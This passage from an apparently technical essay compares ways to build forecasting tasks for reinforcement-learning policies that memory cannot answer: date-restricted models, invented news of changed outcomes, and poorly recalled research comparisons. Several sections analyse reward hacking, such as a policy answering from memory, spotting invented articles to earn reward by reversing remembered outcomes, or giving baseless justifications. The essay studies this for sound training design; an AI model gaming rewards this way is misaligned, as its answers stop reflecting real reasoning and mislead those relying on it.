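A dated policy would turn many old documents into usable tasks. For the 2013 version of DatedGPT, every novel, paper and event from 2014 onward is new. AlphaBet's training events covered only seven months. The longer period would include both booms and recessions, and a builder could pose a question dated 2014 about events in 2020 and grade the answer immediately. Everything in the prompt would have to be dated too, because a modern model could introduce hindsight when it summarizes the story or selects the news. The grader can be modern, except in a design like Gurung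 and Lapata's, where the frozen model that predicts the chapter must not have been trained on it either.

However, these models are weak. DatedGPT matches ordinary models of its size on language tests, but it scores 23% to 24% on the MMLU exam, where guessing gives 25%. PIT-4B averages 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, against 69.2% for the similarly sized Gemma-3-4B and 58.5% for Gemma-3-1B. Kelly and colleagues say the date restriction reduces performance very little and attribute most of the gap to scale. They may be right about the cause, but a builder would still end up with a 4-billion-parameter model about as capable as an ordinary 1-billion-parameter one.

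ChronoGPT's results also suggest that scale matters more than the cutoff date. Its tuned 1999 version won 12.6% of comparisons with a small Qwen chat model, and the 2024 version won only 16.8%. The Qwen model had trained on about 31 times as much text.

Weak models are a particular problem for GRPO, which provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails. A 1.3-billion-parameter model might get enough yes/no forecasting questions right, but it would probably write few useful research plans. Training a dated model as capable as current policies would require far more computing power than the 2,000 GPU-hours used for each DatedGPT model, and perhaps more good-quality old text than exists. The model's knowledge would still be old, and Lee and colleagues point out that such models lack the recent context many forecasts need.

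Existing dated models may be less useful as policies than for measuring how often guessing works on closed-book questions.

### Changing what happened

A builder can change an outcome instead of hiding it from the policy, as Lee and colleagues propose with their invented news of a failed rocket launch. The builder asks a model how likely the event looked at various past dates, and uses the answers to choose when invented news replaces real news. A language model then writes the invented articles in date order, beginning with early signs such as problems in an engine test. The builder checks that the articles are consistent and resemble real news, and sets the forecast date between the switch to invented news and the outcome.

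Mixing real and invented versions makes memory unreliable. Suppose that, on the chosen date, a launch that later succeeded looked 60% likely to succeed. The builder uses the real version 60% of the time and an invented version in which the launch fails 40% of the time. A policy that always answers from memory forecasts 100% and gets an average Brier score of 0.40. Forecasting 60% without reading the later articles gives 0.24, and reading them should lower the score further.

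The 60% estimate is a weak point because the model that supplies it may have memorized the launch's outcome. If that memory raises the estimate to 90%, the builder will use the invented failure only 10% of the time. Answering from memory then scores 0.10, which is better than the 0.18 for a 60% forecast made without that memory, since lower scores are better. Prediction-market prices from the chosen date would be a safer source for the estimate.

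The policy might also learn to recognize invented articles. If it can tell that a language model wrote the news, it can earn the full reward by giving the opposite of the outcome it remembers. Having the same model rewrite the real articles would make the real and invented ones harder to tell apart. Invented evidence may also point too clearly to the outcome. A writer who knows that the rocket must fail will tend to include warning signs, but many real failures come without any, so the policy could learn to read too much into ordinary news.

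Training could also teach false facts. The danger is smaller than if the articles were pretraining text, because GRPO reinforces the policy's own answers and not the articles in its prompt. But the policy would still earn rewards for stating that a successful launch failed, and for trusting the supplied articles over its own knowledge. That habit is useful when the articles are true. Lee and colleagues cite Neeman and colleagues, who found that training on altered documents made models rely more on retrieved text and invent less. However, the habit may also make the policy easier to mislead with fake news.

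The method suits short outcomes much better than long documents. A task builder can reverse the result of a launch, but changing the murderer in a novel means writing a new final chapter. The answer key would then be written by a language model. This would remove the main attraction of withheld-document tasks, which is that people have already written good answers. Mathematics is easier to change because a program can calculate the new answer, as one did for Wu, Zhang and colleagues' random arithmetic.

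### Public results that models recall poorly

Lee and colleagues also suggest asking about comparisons that models recall poorly, such as which of two research ideas worked better. Their main evidence is the study by Wen and colleagues, but that study does not show poor recall. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the cutoff for the models tested, so the models could not have memorized the result. The models' low scores show only that the results were hard to predict.

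The claim that untrained models were no better than chance depends on how a model with no skill would choose. Wen and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. Random guessing would score 25%, while a consistent but uninformed preference would score 50%. GPT-4.1's 51.9% could therefore include some real skill.

The study is better evidence that training on old comparisons helps with new ones. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs (Lee and colleagues give the number as 7,000), and its accuracy on the 1,585 test pairs rose to 77%. But the model learned from the correct labels, without a reward for reasoning. Fine-tuning it on its own written reasoning left its accuracy at about 48%.

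Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tested recall of old results more directly in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks, many of which the models had probably seen in pretraining. Under the same two-order rule, Qwen3-8B without further training got 25.3% right when it reasoned first, about what random guessing would score. This is consistent with poor recall, but the descriptions leave out the methods' names, so the model may have known some results without recognizing the methods. GPT-5 scored 61.1%, which suggests that a builder has to check recall separately for each policy.

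Supervised training raised Qwen3-8B's score to 77.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 69% and 73%. One of the models trained with reinforcement learning also scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test. But on newer pairs from fields other than language, the supervised model scored only 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5.

The reinforcement learning runs also show that poor recall doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Mule and colleagues rewarded the right choice and the right format, but with only two possible answers, a model can often choose correctly without a good reason. One model stopped writing reasoning partway through training, and when they penalized short responses, it repeated the same few sentences. Another justified its choices by calling an idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

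In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) effectively tried another of Lee and colleagues' suggestions, predicting which of two papers would receive more citations. They trained with GRPO on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, all published by 2024. The table gives the percentage of pairs that Qwen3-4B judged correctly in both orders.

| Test | Before training | After training |
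|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 58.1 | 77.3 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Peer-review scores | 65.3 | 79.4 |
| Online attention | 70.5 | 82.6 |

The untrained model did no better on older papers than on those from 2025, so it doesn't seem to have relied much on remembered citation counts. The improvement also persisted on papers published after the base model's release. But the prompts include titles, and the untrained GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the older papers, so a model like that either guesses these pairs easily or recalls them fairly well.

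Training on old comparisons can evidently improve predictions about new research. Lee and colleagues ask the larger question of whether it also improves forecasts of elections, wars or prices. Neither Mule and colleagues nor Tong and colleagues tested this.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Certainty that memory cannot supply the answer | Supply of tasks | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished documents | High, if the content is also private | Small or expensive | High |
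| Removal before pretraining | Good for obscure documents, poor for famous ones | Large, but only for the model's developer | High |
| Dated models | High, apart from misdated text | Very large | Real documents, but a weak policy with old knowledge |
| Changed outcomes | Good, if the policy cannot recognize the invented text | Large for short outcomes | Lower, because the evidence is partly invented |
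| Poorly recalled comparisons | Low, and different for each policy | Very large | Real results, but a narrow kind of question |

Most builders start from an existing model and cannot change its pretraining, so they must rely on unpublished documents, changed outcomes or comparisons the model recalls poorly. The documents a model is least likely to have memorized are also the scarcest, so they are probably most valuable as tests. OpenForesight's results suggest that a policy can still learn something useful from a training set that contains some memorized documents, but a test that contains them cannot show whether it did. A few hundred private documents could therefore be enough to check whether the policy learned to reason from a much larger training set that may include memorized documents.
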